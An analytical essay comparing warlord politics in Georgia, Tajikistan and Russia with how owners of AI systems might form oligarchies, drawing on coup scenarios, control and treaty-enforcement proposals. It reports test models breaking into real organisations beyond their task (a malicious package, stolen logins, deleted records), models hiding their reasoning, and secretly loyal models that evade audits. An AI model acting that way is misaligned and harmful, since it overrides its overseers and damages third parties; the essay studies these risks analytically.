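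In January 1992 the Georgian militia leaders Jaba Ioseliani and Tengiz Kitovani overthrew the elected president. They invited Eduard Shevardnadze, the former Soviet foreign minister, to lead the country because his reputation could bring them foreign recognition and money. Kitovani supposedly warned that within five years he and Ioseliani would be "dogs on a leash or jailed". Driscoll thinks the quotation is almost certainly invented, but both men were in prison by the end of 1995. In Tajikistan, a coalition of militias called the Popular Front seized the capital in December 1992 and installed Emomali Rakhmonov, a little-known farm director.

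In Driscoll's model, each of *n* warlords decides whether to fight or to back a president. If they fight, each expects an equal share of the state's wealth, *v*, minus the cost of fighting, *c*. If at least *s* of them back a president, foreign governments recognise him, and aid and investment raise the state's wealth to *v*\*. The president needs only *s* warlords to stay in power, so he pays that many and gives his other backers nothing. Each of the *s* warlords gets just enough to make a coup not worth trying, which is *pv*\* − *c*, where *p* is the chance that a coup would succeed.

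Nobody knows in advance whom the president will choose, so backing him is a gamble. If *k* warlords back him and a warlord who stays out can expect *r*, joining pays when

(*s* / *k*) × (*pv*\* − *c*) ≥ *r*.

Suppose there are ten warlords, the state is worth 120 in wartime and 200 in peace, fighting costs each warlord 4, and a coup has a 10 per cent chance of success. War is then worth 8 to each warlord. A president who needs four warlords pays them 16 each and keeps 136. If eight warlords back him, each has an even chance of getting 16, which is worth 8, the same as fighting. A ninth would do worse by joining than by fighting, so two stay out and the war continues at a lower level. If those two then lose a refuge across the border and staying out is worth only 6, all ten join, even though six will end up with nothing.

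The president does so well because he makes a single offer that the warlords can only accept or reject. If the four he needs could bargain as a group, they could demand more. The model also always allows another outcome, in which every warlord fights because he expects the others to. In that case, offering more foreign aid may only make the capital more worth fighting for.

Militia captains kept fighting over checkpoints and markets for a while after they backed a president, to show that they were worth buying off. Driscoll interviewed 173 former militia members, 84 of them Georgian. Almost half of the Georgians had changed commanders during the civil war, and nearly four-fifths did so in the struggle for government jobs that followed. A captain who seemed to be losing could therefore lose his men quickly. In August 1995 a car bomb narrowly failed to kill Shevardnadze, and most people blamed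 Ioseliani. Members of Ioseliani's own militia who now worked for the interior ministry rushed to arrest him.

Driscoll (2009), in *Commitment Problems or Bidding Wars?*, also traces the careers of 97 Tajik commanders who led militias in the civil war. Between 1992 and 1997, 58 of them joined the government side, mostly in the security ministries, and kept their men. Only 16 of the 58 were still there in December 2006. The state lost about three a year, roughly a quarter of them through death.

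| Commanders | Estimated median years in the state | Median for all others |
|---|---|---|
| With ties to Uzbekistan | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| From the Pamir mountains | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| With careers in the Soviet security services | 11.6 | 6.3 |

Nearly all the commanders with ties to Uzbekistan had fought for the Popular Front, which installed Rakhmonov, yet they were the first to go. Driscoll attributes this to the risk that Uzbekistan might have helped them seize power. None of the commanders from the Pamirs had fought for the Popular Front, but they lived far from the capital and had no foreign patron, so they were much less dangerous to the president. After accounting for these differences, Driscoll found that which side a commander had fought on made no difference to how long he lasted. Only ten commanders had ties to Uzbekistan and eleven came from the Pamirs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

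Mahmud Khudoberdiev, a former Soviet officer with Uzbek support, was an ally of President Rakhmonov who twice rebelled against him. In early 1996 he and another commander surrounded the capital, and Rakhmonov appeased them with government posts. By the time Khudoberdiev rebelled again in August 1997, a peace agreement had brought opposition militias into the state's forces. With their help, Rakhmonov was able to defeat him instead of meeting his demands.

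Shesterinina (2018), in *Author-Critic Forum*, questions whether the warlords foresaw as much as the model assumes. The people Driscoll interviewed already knew how events had turned out, and may have remembered more planning than there was. Driscoll found many of them through other interviewees, which could have left out fighters who had gone abroad. The career records don't depend on memory, and they are strong evidence that the president removed his backers one by one. But they cannot show that the backers knew they were gambling when they installed him.

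### Putin's terms and Wagner's mutiny

Russia's richest businessmen had no armies in the 1990s, but they could bribe officials and judges, much as Indonesia's did after Suharto. Some also owned television channels, which helped Boris Yeltsin win re-election in 1996. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and met about twenty of them at the Kremlin that July. By most accounts, he let them keep their companies as long as they stayed out of politics.

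Vladimir Gusinsky, whose television channel had criticised Putin, had already spent three days in jail that June. He agreed to sell his media company to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom, and prosecutors dropped the charges. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the authorities had used his detention to force the sale. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, financed opposition parties, and police arrested him in October 2003. He spent ten years in prison, and the main part of his oil company, Yukos, went to the state oil company Rosneft.

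This resembles a sultanistic oligarchy, because property came to depend on one man who could overrule all the others. The fit is imperfect, since Putin rules through a large state and the size of his own fortune is unknown. If he owns little, he is a member of the elite under Winters's definitions and not an oligarch, but that would make little difference to the businessmen who depend on him. Staying out of politics has not always protected them. Since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, prosecutors have taken many private companies for the state, including Moscow's Domodedovo airport in 2025.

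Putin also let one businessman, Yevgeny Prigozhin, build an army. Prigozhin had grown rich from state catering contracts and ran Wagner, a private military company that fought in Syria, several African countries and Ukraine. In 2022 and 2023 it recruited tens of thousands of prisoners for the battle of Bakhmut. Wagner's men took their orders from Prigozhin, but the state paid them, and Putin later said this had come to more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, in a single year.

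In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered all such units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have taken Wagner out of Prigozhin's control. Like Caesar in 49 BC, he marched rather than give up his army. On 24 June his men occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don without a fight, and a column set off for Moscow. It shot down several aircraft and met little resistance on the ground, but no large army unit joined it. Prigozhin turned it back, by his account 200 kilometres from the capital, after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal that let him go free.

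Ramzan Kadyrov, the head of Chechnya, also had thousands of men personally loyal to him, and he sent some to oppose the mutiny. He was a less dangerous client than Prigozhin because he depended on Moscow's money and had little support outside his own region, rather like the Pamir commanders in Tajikistan. Prigozhin had a national following and experienced troops within a day's drive of Moscow.

Two months after the mutiny, Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died when their plane crashed north-west of Moscow. American officials thought an explosion on board had probably brought it down, and the Kremlin denied involvement. The defence ministry and the National Guard absorbed many of Wagner's fighters.

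## Which kind of oligarchy rulers who command AI would form

Prigozhin could threaten Moscow because thousands of soldiers obeyed him. The owners of the leading AI companies have no soldiers, though several are much richer than he was. But their companies have built AI models that can break into other people's computer networks, which is a form of force. Whether the owners count as armed depends on whose instructions those models follow and on who can compel the owners.

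### Who is armed in December 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reported nine days earlier that several of its models had escaped a test environment. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment of how the models had behaved.

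Each model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target machine. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise covered it, and deleted some of the company's records.

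Nobody had ordered attacks on these organisations. Anthropic found that the models pursued no goal beyond the exercise and did not try to hide their actions, but explained away evidence that their targets were real. When Anthropic re-created part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The incidents are good evidence that the companies have offensive tools, but much weaker evidence that anyone could command those tools reliably in a fight.

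The models in these tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on the versions it sells, so the company largely decides whether customers can use its models as weapons. OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it planned to release its Astra model widely but to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

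On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Two private companies therefore knew something about other people's defences that would have been valuable to a thief or a spy. They told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

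Reporting the weaknesses does not prove that the companies are disarmed, since an armed baron might also have warned his king about a weak wall. An investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is better evidence. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies in October, having begun the investigation that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi 2026) adds that the demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October, while Anthropic was pitching its first public share sale to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

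A company that ignored such a demand would have to answer to a federal court, and the officers who enforce that court's orders do not work for the company. Some of the rich own AI models, which are unusually dangerous property, but this is still a civil oligarchy by Winters's tests. The police and the army obey the state, no council of owners governs the country, and no single owner can overrule the others.

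Winters also treats the United States as a civil oligarchy. In PBS's *How Oligarchs Dominate Our Democracies* (2026), he says its richest members can play golf while others defend their fortunes. He told Democracy Now! that force and fear upheld such steep inequality in earlier societies, whereas Americans live with it while voting and speaking freely. He calls this "participatory inequality".

Asked about AI in the same interview, Winters said that very few people control it, that they are determined to run it for profit, and that it may put enormous numbers of people out of work. He thought this could destabilise society. He did not mention weapons, so applying his typology to AI forces (weapons, policing and cyber operations that need few or no human soldiers) goes beyond what he said there.

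### The comparison with feudal lords

Many writers prefer to compare AI owners with feudal lords. In Spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin likens their relationship with politicians to the barons' relationship with King John at Runnymede, where John accepted Magna Carta. As evidence, Kotkin writes that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada, and that technology companies increasingly control what people read and watch. The comparison with countries appears to use a company's stock market value and a country's annual output, which makes the companies look larger than they are.

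The barons at Runnymede had soldiers, and castles where they could hold out against the king. An AI company's nearest equivalent to a castle is a data centre, but the company would have nobody to keep out police who came with a court order.

The company could still refuse to serve the government. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that AI companies might bring a country to a halt, much as a national strike would, by denying it access to systems it depends on. Carvalho thinks they could also punish disfavoured firms by quietly giving them worse AI agents. These threats are serious, but refusing service works only while the government is unwilling or unable to take over the company, and it is less effective if a rival will supply the same service.

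Other writers use feudalism to describe the customers. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues that people depend on a few large platforms and produce valuable data for them without pay, much as serfs worked land they could not leave. Carvalho replies that these platforms are less of a break with ordinary capitalism than Varoufakis believes, because they still need skilled employees. Platforms also cannot force users to return, as lords could with runaway serfs, and can only make leaving inconvenient.

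Carvalho's comparison suggests that a future AI elite could be worse than feudal lords. The lords specialised in violence, so they needed peasants to grow their food and stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates. Those relationships came with obligations. Owners with sufficiently capable AI and robots might need hardly anyone.

Today's owners still depend on the people who work for them. Kotkin quotes Jim Wunderman, former head of a Californian business association, as saying that technology executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees". Feudal lords had a similar weakness, since a lord whose men deserted him could not hold his land for long. The comparison between owners and lords fits best on this point, but advanced AI might change that dependence.

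### Five ways to seize a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could take over a country without persuading many others to help. It assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. The danger is that leaders might openly make AI systems loyal only to themselves, developers might build in a secret loyalty, or a few people might keep the strongest systems for their own use.

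Some rulers have fallen because human soldiers refused orders. Marcos lost power partly because Colonel Balbas would not fire howitzers on the rebels. If AI systems that obeyed only Marcos had controlled the howitzers, he would not have needed the colonel's consent.

A plotter would not need to control the whole army either. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. If a hacker disabled 700 of an army's 1,000 combat robots and took control of 200, the hacker would command only a fifth of the army but would outnumber the remaining 100 robots by two to one.

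The table classifies Forethought's five main scenarios by Winters's tests. The classifications in the last column are inferences, since Forethought does not use his terms.

| Scenario | Who commands the AI forces | Closest kind of oligarchy |
|---|---|---|
| A president with exclusive hacking tools takes over the army's robots and disbands the legislature | A head of state | Sultanistic |
| A head of state uses AI strategists to win elections, stages a cyberattack, blames foreigners and takes emergency powers | A head of state, who still relies on human soldiers | Sultanistic |
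| The director of a national AI project makes the army's weapons secretly loyal to himself and surrounds the White House | A project director | Sultanistic |
| A company chief facing a break-up has his robots build tiny drones, which attack officials and patrol the capital | A company chief | Warring at first, then sultanistic |
| A few officers hack the army's AI adviser so that it tells everyone their coup has already won | Several officers, who still rely on human soldiers | Ruling, if they go on governing together and grow rich |

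Only the company chief is clearly an oligarch when he acts. The project director holds a government appointment and the officers draw salaries, so Winters would class them as elites until they acquired great fortunes.

Four of the five scenarios end with one person in charge, but "sultanistic" may be the wrong word for the result. A sultanistic ruler leaves other oligarchs their property, as Suharto did with the businessmen he found useful. A ruler whose AI systems could run the mines, banks and factories would need such people much less, and Forethought argues that he could replace even his closest allies. If he took everything, the country would have one owner and no oligarchy, because all of Winters's kinds of oligarchy assume several rich people. The label depends on whether he leaves the others their fortunes, and the scenarios end before that is settled.

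The officers' coup is the only one that ends with a group in power. It works by deceiving human soldiers, who might turn on the plotters once they learned the truth. After taking power, the group would have to agree on who controls the hacking tools. If one officer kept the tools from the others, the junta could become one-man rule without another coup, much as Riina came to control the Sicilian Commission while it continued to meet.

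All five classifications depend on the AI systems obeying somebody. If the systems obeyed no human, none of the four kinds of oligarchy would apply. Forethought considers a coup by people who wrongly believe their systems are loyal, and thinks it might succeed at first, until the systems took power for themselves. The Claude break-ins were far milder, and the models kept to their assigned exercises, but they did things that nobody running the tests wanted.

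### Chips, weights, weapons and instructions

Forethought is mainly concerned with one country and one winner. Several rulers could coexist only if none of them controlled everything that AI forces depend on. These forces need chips to run on, weapons to use, and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The forces also depend on the instructions built into the model, which determine whose orders it follows when orders conflict.

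Winters designed his categories for human soldiers, so the following table is an inference from them.

| Kind | Chips and weights | Weapons | Whose orders prevail | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each ruler has his own | Each ruler has his own | Each ruler's, over his own systems | The rulers set up a body that can punish them, or one gains control of the others' systems |
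| Ruling | Each member has his own, or they share them | Separate forces, or mostly a common one | The shared body's | One member wins over most of the separate forces, or can command the common one alone |
| Sultanistic | The strongman's, or other people's with his permission | The strongman's | The strongman's | Somebody else gets enough chips and weapons to resist him |
| Civil | Private owners', under the law | The state's | The law's, above any person's | Weapons start to obey one person even when his orders are illegal |

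Instructions matter most because they determine whom the AI obeys. Forethought imagines a country that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Sulla's soldiers at Nola also had two conflicting orders, but they could argue about them, and nearly all his officers left. With robots, the developers would decide which order prevails during training, perhaps without realising it. A country could then move from a civil to a sultanistic oligarchy even though the same taxpayers were still paying for the same machines.

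Separate ownership does not guarantee separate command. Suppose each of the five landowners in the valley has 100 armed drones, all running a model made by Ames's company. If the model is secretly loyal to Ames, he commands all 500 drones. The other four believe they are deterring one another, but Ames already rules the valley. If Boyle and Cole had built their own models, Ames would have 300 drones against 200, and his victory would no longer be certain.

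Riina had to win over other bosses' men one at a time, and any of them could have betrayed him. A secret loyalty built into a widely used model would reach every buyer at once. Forethought adds that AI systems could pass the loyalty on to models they help design, so it might have been planted years before an army bought a model. Buyers would struggle to find it if only the model's maker had the skill to check.

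Copying works against a strongman, however. A soldier can fight for only one side at a time, but a model could serve both, because a thief could copy its weights and retrain the copy to be loyal to him. Carvalho repeats a warning from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that such thefts could be fairly easy. Stolen weights can create a rival quickly, but the danger he poses depends on his chips and weapons. A thief with enough chips for 10,000 copies would still be weak against a strongman who could run a million.

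The cost of the whole system therefore affects which kind of oligarchy is more likely. Carvalho thinks that if advanced AI were cheap, small organisations could run their own and the leading companies would lose much of their power. If the weapons were cheap too, many people could arm themselves, as many lords could when a small castle was enough to hold off an army, and this would favour a warring oligarchy. If both remained very expensive, only a few could afford them, and AI forces might help their owners subdue rivals, as cannon helped the French crown subdue its lords.

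### When companies merge with the security state

Carvalho describes a gradual route to concentrated power without a coup. He presents it as a worst case rather than a forecast. Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, data and copyright. They then help finance the companies, favour a few of them and protect their models from spies. Because the models could design weapons of mass destruction, the companies become entangled with the army and the intelligence agencies until the boundary between them disappears. Carvalho calls the result "the AI complex".

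He expects the complex to absorb much of the economy as well. A firm that has dismissed most of its staff and rebuilt its work around AI cannot easily go back, so its AI supplier can raise prices and take most of the profit. As people lose their jobs, the state collects less income tax and has to rely on taxes from AI companies, which then gain a say in how it spends the money. Forethought makes a similar comparison with countries that depend on oil and other resources, whose governments often become less accountable because they do not need taxes from ordinary citizens. In both accounts, a few companies would end up paying for most of the army, though this would not in itself give them command of it.

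The classification depends on which person or body would have final authority inside the AI complex, which Carvalho does not specify. If courts could still overrule everyone in it, the country would remain a civil oligarchy with very powerful contractors. If company chiefs and officials governed through a common board and could discipline one another, it would be a ruling oligarchy. If the president could remove any of them at will, and they could not appeal to a court, it would be sultanistic. Carvalho warns that such concentrated power would be even more dangerous if an authoritarian state took it over.

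Some of what happened in 2026 resembles the early stages of his scenario. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that Anthropic and OpenAI were working with the Trump administration to deal with the encryption flaws. The two companies say they have tightened security around their most capable models. But another part of the government was investigating both companies, which suggests that they had not merged with the state on equal terms.

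The investigation could itself be a sign of a different change, from civil towards sultanistic oligarchy. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for its executives' testimony appears to confirm this. If officials choose their targets according to who has pleased the president, a company's property depends on his favour, as Gusinsky's did under Putin. The change would then be under way even though no owner or official had acquired any robots. But the FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and demanded testimony from people at other AI companies it did not name, so these events do not settle whether officials are choosing targets this way. Better evidence would be how the FTC treats two companies with similar safety records but different relations with the White House.

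### Rulers who want power or a cause

Winters defines oligarchs by their defence of wealth, but several of the plotters Forethought describes have other motives. The project director fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology and promises the country "a more rational governance structure". The officers think their civilian government is about to ruin national security. Only the company chief, who acts when the government tries to break up his business, has a motive close to wealth defence.

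Rulers' motives affect what might persuade them to give up their weapons, though not which kind of oligarchy they form. A ruler who believes his rivals will destroy the country has no reason to give them up in exchange for a guarantee that he can keep his shares.

Carvalho gives another reason to doubt that the motives of earlier elites would apply to rulers who command AI. European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because they feared revolution and because strikes and riots stopped production. If robots did the work, strikes would do the owners little harm. Surveillance could also make revolt harder. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest, and that the systems helped suppress it.

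The rich might even have less to fear from taxes. In one of Carvalho's examples, a family owns a car factory, sells the cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and servants, paying tax at several stages. The family then converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food and do its housework. It no longer sells anything or pays wages, so there are no transactions to tax. But a government could still tax the land and the robots if it had police who could seize them. The family would be safe from taxation only if it could resist the police, and then it would no longer be disarmed, as the rich are in a civil oligarchy.

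Winters expects mass unemployment from AI to make society less stable, which suggests a different future from Carvalho's. Both could be right about different periods. AI can replace office workers before robots can guard a house or keep a power station running. In those years the owners would face more angry people and would still depend on human police to protect them. Later, if machines could do everything, the threat from the poor might fade, but each ruler would still have to worry about others who commanded machines.

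AI may also make it harder to separate wealth from weapons. Henry VII could fine a lord for keeping too many armed retainers and leave him his land, because the land was not itself a weapon. The company chief in Forethought's scenario owns factories and general-purpose robots, which are ordinary wealth until he orders them to build drones. Disarming him would mean taking much of his property or controlling how he used it. A chief who cared only about money would resist that almost as strongly as one who wanted to rule.

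The same problem already exists on a smaller scale. An inspector who counted Anthropic's chips and buildings would learn very little about whether the company was armed. The inspector would also need to know which safeguards the company's models ran with and who had the authority to switch them off.

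## Which restraints on armed oligarchs would hold with AI forces

Many of the arrangements that kept armed oligarchs at peace relied on features of soldiers, castles and ships that AI forces might lack. For example, when Antony and Octavian met on the river island near Bologna, each could see the legions the other had brought. Rulers with AI forces would find it much harder to judge one another's strength.

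No rulers have yet faced one another with AI forces. History shows what each restraint depended on, but we mostly have to infer whether AI forces would meet the same conditions. The little direct evidence we have comes from tests of current models and reports by people inside the companies that make them.

### Strength that rivals can see

Mutual deterrence works only if each side knows roughly what it would be attacking. Genoa's clans built their towers where everyone could see them, but Riina recruited in secret, and many of his rivals in the Sicilian Mafia did not learn how strong he was until he began killing them.

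Much of the AI companies' strength is hidden too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than the ones they sell and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some people at the companies want to keep future models for internal use only. A rival who judged either company by its products would already underestimate it, and would underestimate it even more under that policy.

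Mills's sources are anonymous. They were worried about safety, not war, and none accuses a company of hiding its strength to surprise a rival. Outsiders have also seen some of what the hidden models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

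Even the owners of AI forces may not know exactly what they have, unlike a medieval baron, who knew how thick his own walls were. According to Mills, researchers have found that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it.

Hidden strength can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose Ames and Boyle are dividing land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If they have equal chances of winning, each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer an even split. Then Ames secretly acquires an AI model that raises his chance to 80 per cent, and he now expects 70 from a war. Boyle still thinks the chances are even and insists on at least 40. That leaves Ames no more than 60, so he prefers to fight. If Boyle knew Ames's real chances, he would settle for as little as 10, and they could agree.

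Ames could try to prove his strength by showing Boyle the model, but if his advantage comes from a flaw in Boyle's computer systems, Boyle will fix the flaw. Many cyber weapons stop working once the victim knows about them, unlike a castle, which was no weaker after enemies had seen it.

Seeing a rival's strength clearly can also start a war if that strength is changing fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. A leading country might then attack before a rival overtook it, or a country falling behind might attack while it still had a chance. Medieval lords could also overtake one another, but building castles and gathering men usually took them years.

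Forethought wants AI companies to report what all their models can do, including those that only their own staff use. The reports would go to employees, government officials, legislators from every major party and independent auditors. Lepidus made a similar check when he searched the island for hidden soldiers before Antony and Octavian crossed to it. The auditors would have a harder job, because soldiers on a small island are easier to find than an ability nobody has thought to test for.

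### Soldiers who might refuse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the need for soldiers and police restrains governments in two ways. If a government badly mistreats its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, the forces may stage a coup or stand aside while somebody else overthrows it. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole units.

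Automation weakens both restraints. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems a government can control do not build up power of their own or challenge orders out of conviction. Their argument is theoretical and concerns governments and their citizens, but the same reasoning applies to rival rulers. At Brundisium, the soldiers of Antony and Octavian pressed their leaders to make peace. If the two men had commanded drones instead, nobody in either camp would have had the power to do this.

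But human soldiers also contributed to some conflicts. Sulla's men urged him to march on Rome, and Octavian evicted Italian farmers to give land to his veterans, which led to a revolt. A ruler with drones would have no veterans to reward. Automation would therefore remove some causes of war along with one of the strongest restraints on it, and the historical cases cannot show which effect would be larger.

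Rulers with AI forces would still have to fear something like desertion. Octavian took over Lepidus's army by appealing to the soldiers in their camp. A rival could try to hack the machines instead, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a successful hacker gains the forces the victim loses. If two rulers have 1,000 drones each and one captures 300 of the other's, he leads by 1,300 to 700 before any shooting starts. The prospect of such a gain makes a surprise attack more tempting than it was for most commanders of human armies.

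AI forces may also all obey or all refuse an order. Suppose a ruler needs ten units to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If the units are human and decide independently, all ten will obey only about 11 per cent of the time. If they are robots that run the same model and always decide alike, all ten will obey 80 per cent of the time. Real soldiers influence one another, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a ruler with identical machines still depends on fewer independent decisions.

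Some legal scholars want to replace the soldier's refusal with machines built to refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that developers design AI agents to obey the law. These agents would have legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, as Hernandez Delgado (2025) explains in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation of the proposal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before giving agents any government power, officials should verify that they will obey the law even when told to break it.

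Current models fall far short of this standard. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes tests in which AI agents did realistic tasks to which European Union law applied. On average they complied 31 per cent of the time. When the testers told them which country's law applied and gave them its text, with worked examples of the breaches to avoid, the average rose to 44 per cent. The best model reached 70 per cent. These results are a poor basis for trusting a model with weapons, although it might refuse an order to attack a parliament more reliably than it follows commercial rules.

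Machines designed to follow the law also need a way to determine which law applies. Forethought warns that it is unclear how AI systems should act when different parties make contradictory legal claims, a problem Sulla's soldiers faced at Nola. It is harder among rulers with no state above them. In a warring oligarchy, each ruler makes the law in his own domain, so his robots could invade a neighbour without breaking that law.

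### What the rivals would lose by fighting

A war between rulers with AI forces might harm them less than earlier wars harmed oligarchs, because they would lose machines that their factories could replace. Other people would suffer much of the damage, as villagers did in Franconia. But AI might help rulers develop new weapons of mass destruction, in which case whoever started a war could lose everything.

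*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could make threats of retaliation more believable. A ruler could set his forces to strike back if attacked, even if retaliating would hurt him too. This strengthens deterrence, but it becomes dangerous if two rulers make conflicting commitments. If each has set his forces to fight unless he gets 60 per cent of a disputed province, their forces will go to war even if both rulers have changed their minds.

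Genoa's clans had another reason to keep the peace, since they could earn money from piracy only by working together. Rulers of AI forces would have a similar reason while they depended on one another for chips, energy or raw materials. Making advanced chips currently requires suppliers in several countries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries to prevent one group from gaining too much power. This would also give rivals something to lose by fighting, at least until one of them could make everything it needed at home.

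Castles let barons withdraw from a realm. An owner who had contributed to a common AI force could withdraw his chips or cut off the electricity he supplied, if he could keep the ruler's forces out of his data centre. Withdrawing a model would be less effective, because the ruler may have kept a copy.

A common enemy could still unite rivals, and the most obvious new one is an AI system that no human controls, since every ruler would lose if it took over. There are signs that fear of such a system can bring competitors closer. According to Mills, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead said that development was becoming too fast to keep safe.

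These statements are much weaker evidence than a treaty, and each company may believe that its own models are safer than its rival's. The Genoese also had the advantage of a visible enemy, since Barbarossa's army was plainly outside their walls. An uncontrolled AI system might start inside one ruler's own forces, and he might hide the problem to avoid looking weak.

### A treaty with its own army

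Rivals who would both gain from peace may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a promise later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It kept Caesar and Pompey from disarming together in 50 BC.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that advanced AI could solve such problems. Groups with different values could agree on a compromise, design AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person.

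Computers can store many copies of an agreement and correct errors in them, so the terms need not change over time. The stored version could be an AI system, not just a text. Before the agreement took effect, the system could question the parties about a wide range of borderline cases and record their answers.

When a new dispute arose, the parties would start fresh copies of the original system, because these copies would have had no time to drift from its goal. Each copy would get a differently worded summary of the case, and the copies would compare their conclusions. Other copies would handle daily enforcement, but their supervisors would keep testing them and often reset them to an earlier state.

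The alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend, is hard and unsolved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think building an enforcer would require solving only an easier version of it. The enforcer would not have to be much cleverer than people, and once it was dominant it could keep more dangerous systems out of use. Its designers could therefore use slow and expensive checks.

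The paper claims only that such institutions are feasible. It states with confidence that AI systems could preserve information, but with less certainty that designers could give them the right goals and keep those goals from drifting. It also suggests that rulers might want an enforcer because AI could make technology and politics change many times faster. A ruler could then face a lifetime's worth of wars and upheavals within a few years, and might not survive them without strong institutions.

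*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes two forms such an agreement between countries might take. Each country could restrict its own automated forces so that they could not break the agreement, in a way the other could verify. Or both could rely on "treaty bots", which would belong to neither country and would enforce the agreement.

Treaty bots would be the closest equivalent to Genoa's podestà, but they would be trustworthy for a different reason. The podestà defended the weaker clan because he would lose his salary if the stronger one took over, so the Genoese could judge his loyalty from his interests. An AI enforcer might have no use for a salary and no relatives who could marry into a clan. That would make it harder to bribe, but the parties could not judge its loyalty in the same way and would have to inspect the system itself.

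The enforcer in *AGI and Lock-in* would also be far stronger than the podestà. Its designers would give it overwhelming military and economic power, so that nobody could defy it. Suppose Ames and Boyle have 100 drones each. If the enforcer has 40 and Ames secretly gains control of it, he leads by 140 to 100, and Boyle can still resist. If the enforcer has 1,000, Ames leads by 1,100 to 100 and can rule alone. An overwhelming enforcer is better at stopping ordinary attacks, but a weak one limits the damage if somebody corrupts it. As long as nobody can verify an AI system's loyalty, the Genoese choice of a weak enforcer looks safer.

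### Who builds the enforcer and who can change it

Whoever builds the enforcer could give it a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that test models with narrow hidden loyalties could escape audits that examined only their outward behaviour. The parties to an agreement would therefore want auditors to examine the enforcer's internal workings, its training data and the code that produced it.

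Forethought favours this kind of access but says it may not be enough if one AI project is far ahead of the rest. Outsiders would lack the skill to check the project, so it would probably audit itself with its own AI systems, which might share the loyalty they were looking for. If several projects had similar abilities, each could check the others' work. So an enforcer is easiest to trust when the rivals are already fairly equal, which was also true in Genoa.

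*AGI and Lock-in* is more optimistic about testing. Testers could put many copies of a system through simulated crises that it could not distinguish from real ones. They could also study the calculations behind its decisions, which nobody could do with a podestà. But the paper acknowledges that a disloyal system might behave loyally until it faced a situation the testers could not reproduce. It expects AI tools to make future systems easier to understand, although Mills's sources describe today's most advanced models as becoming harder to understand.

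A faithful enforcer could still become dangerous if someone altered it later. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code calculated from its weights, as soon as training ends. Officials would store copies of the code in several safe places and regularly check that the model still matched it. The Genoese had the podestà's contract read out before the assembly of his home city for a similar reason, since terms that so many people had heard were hard to change.

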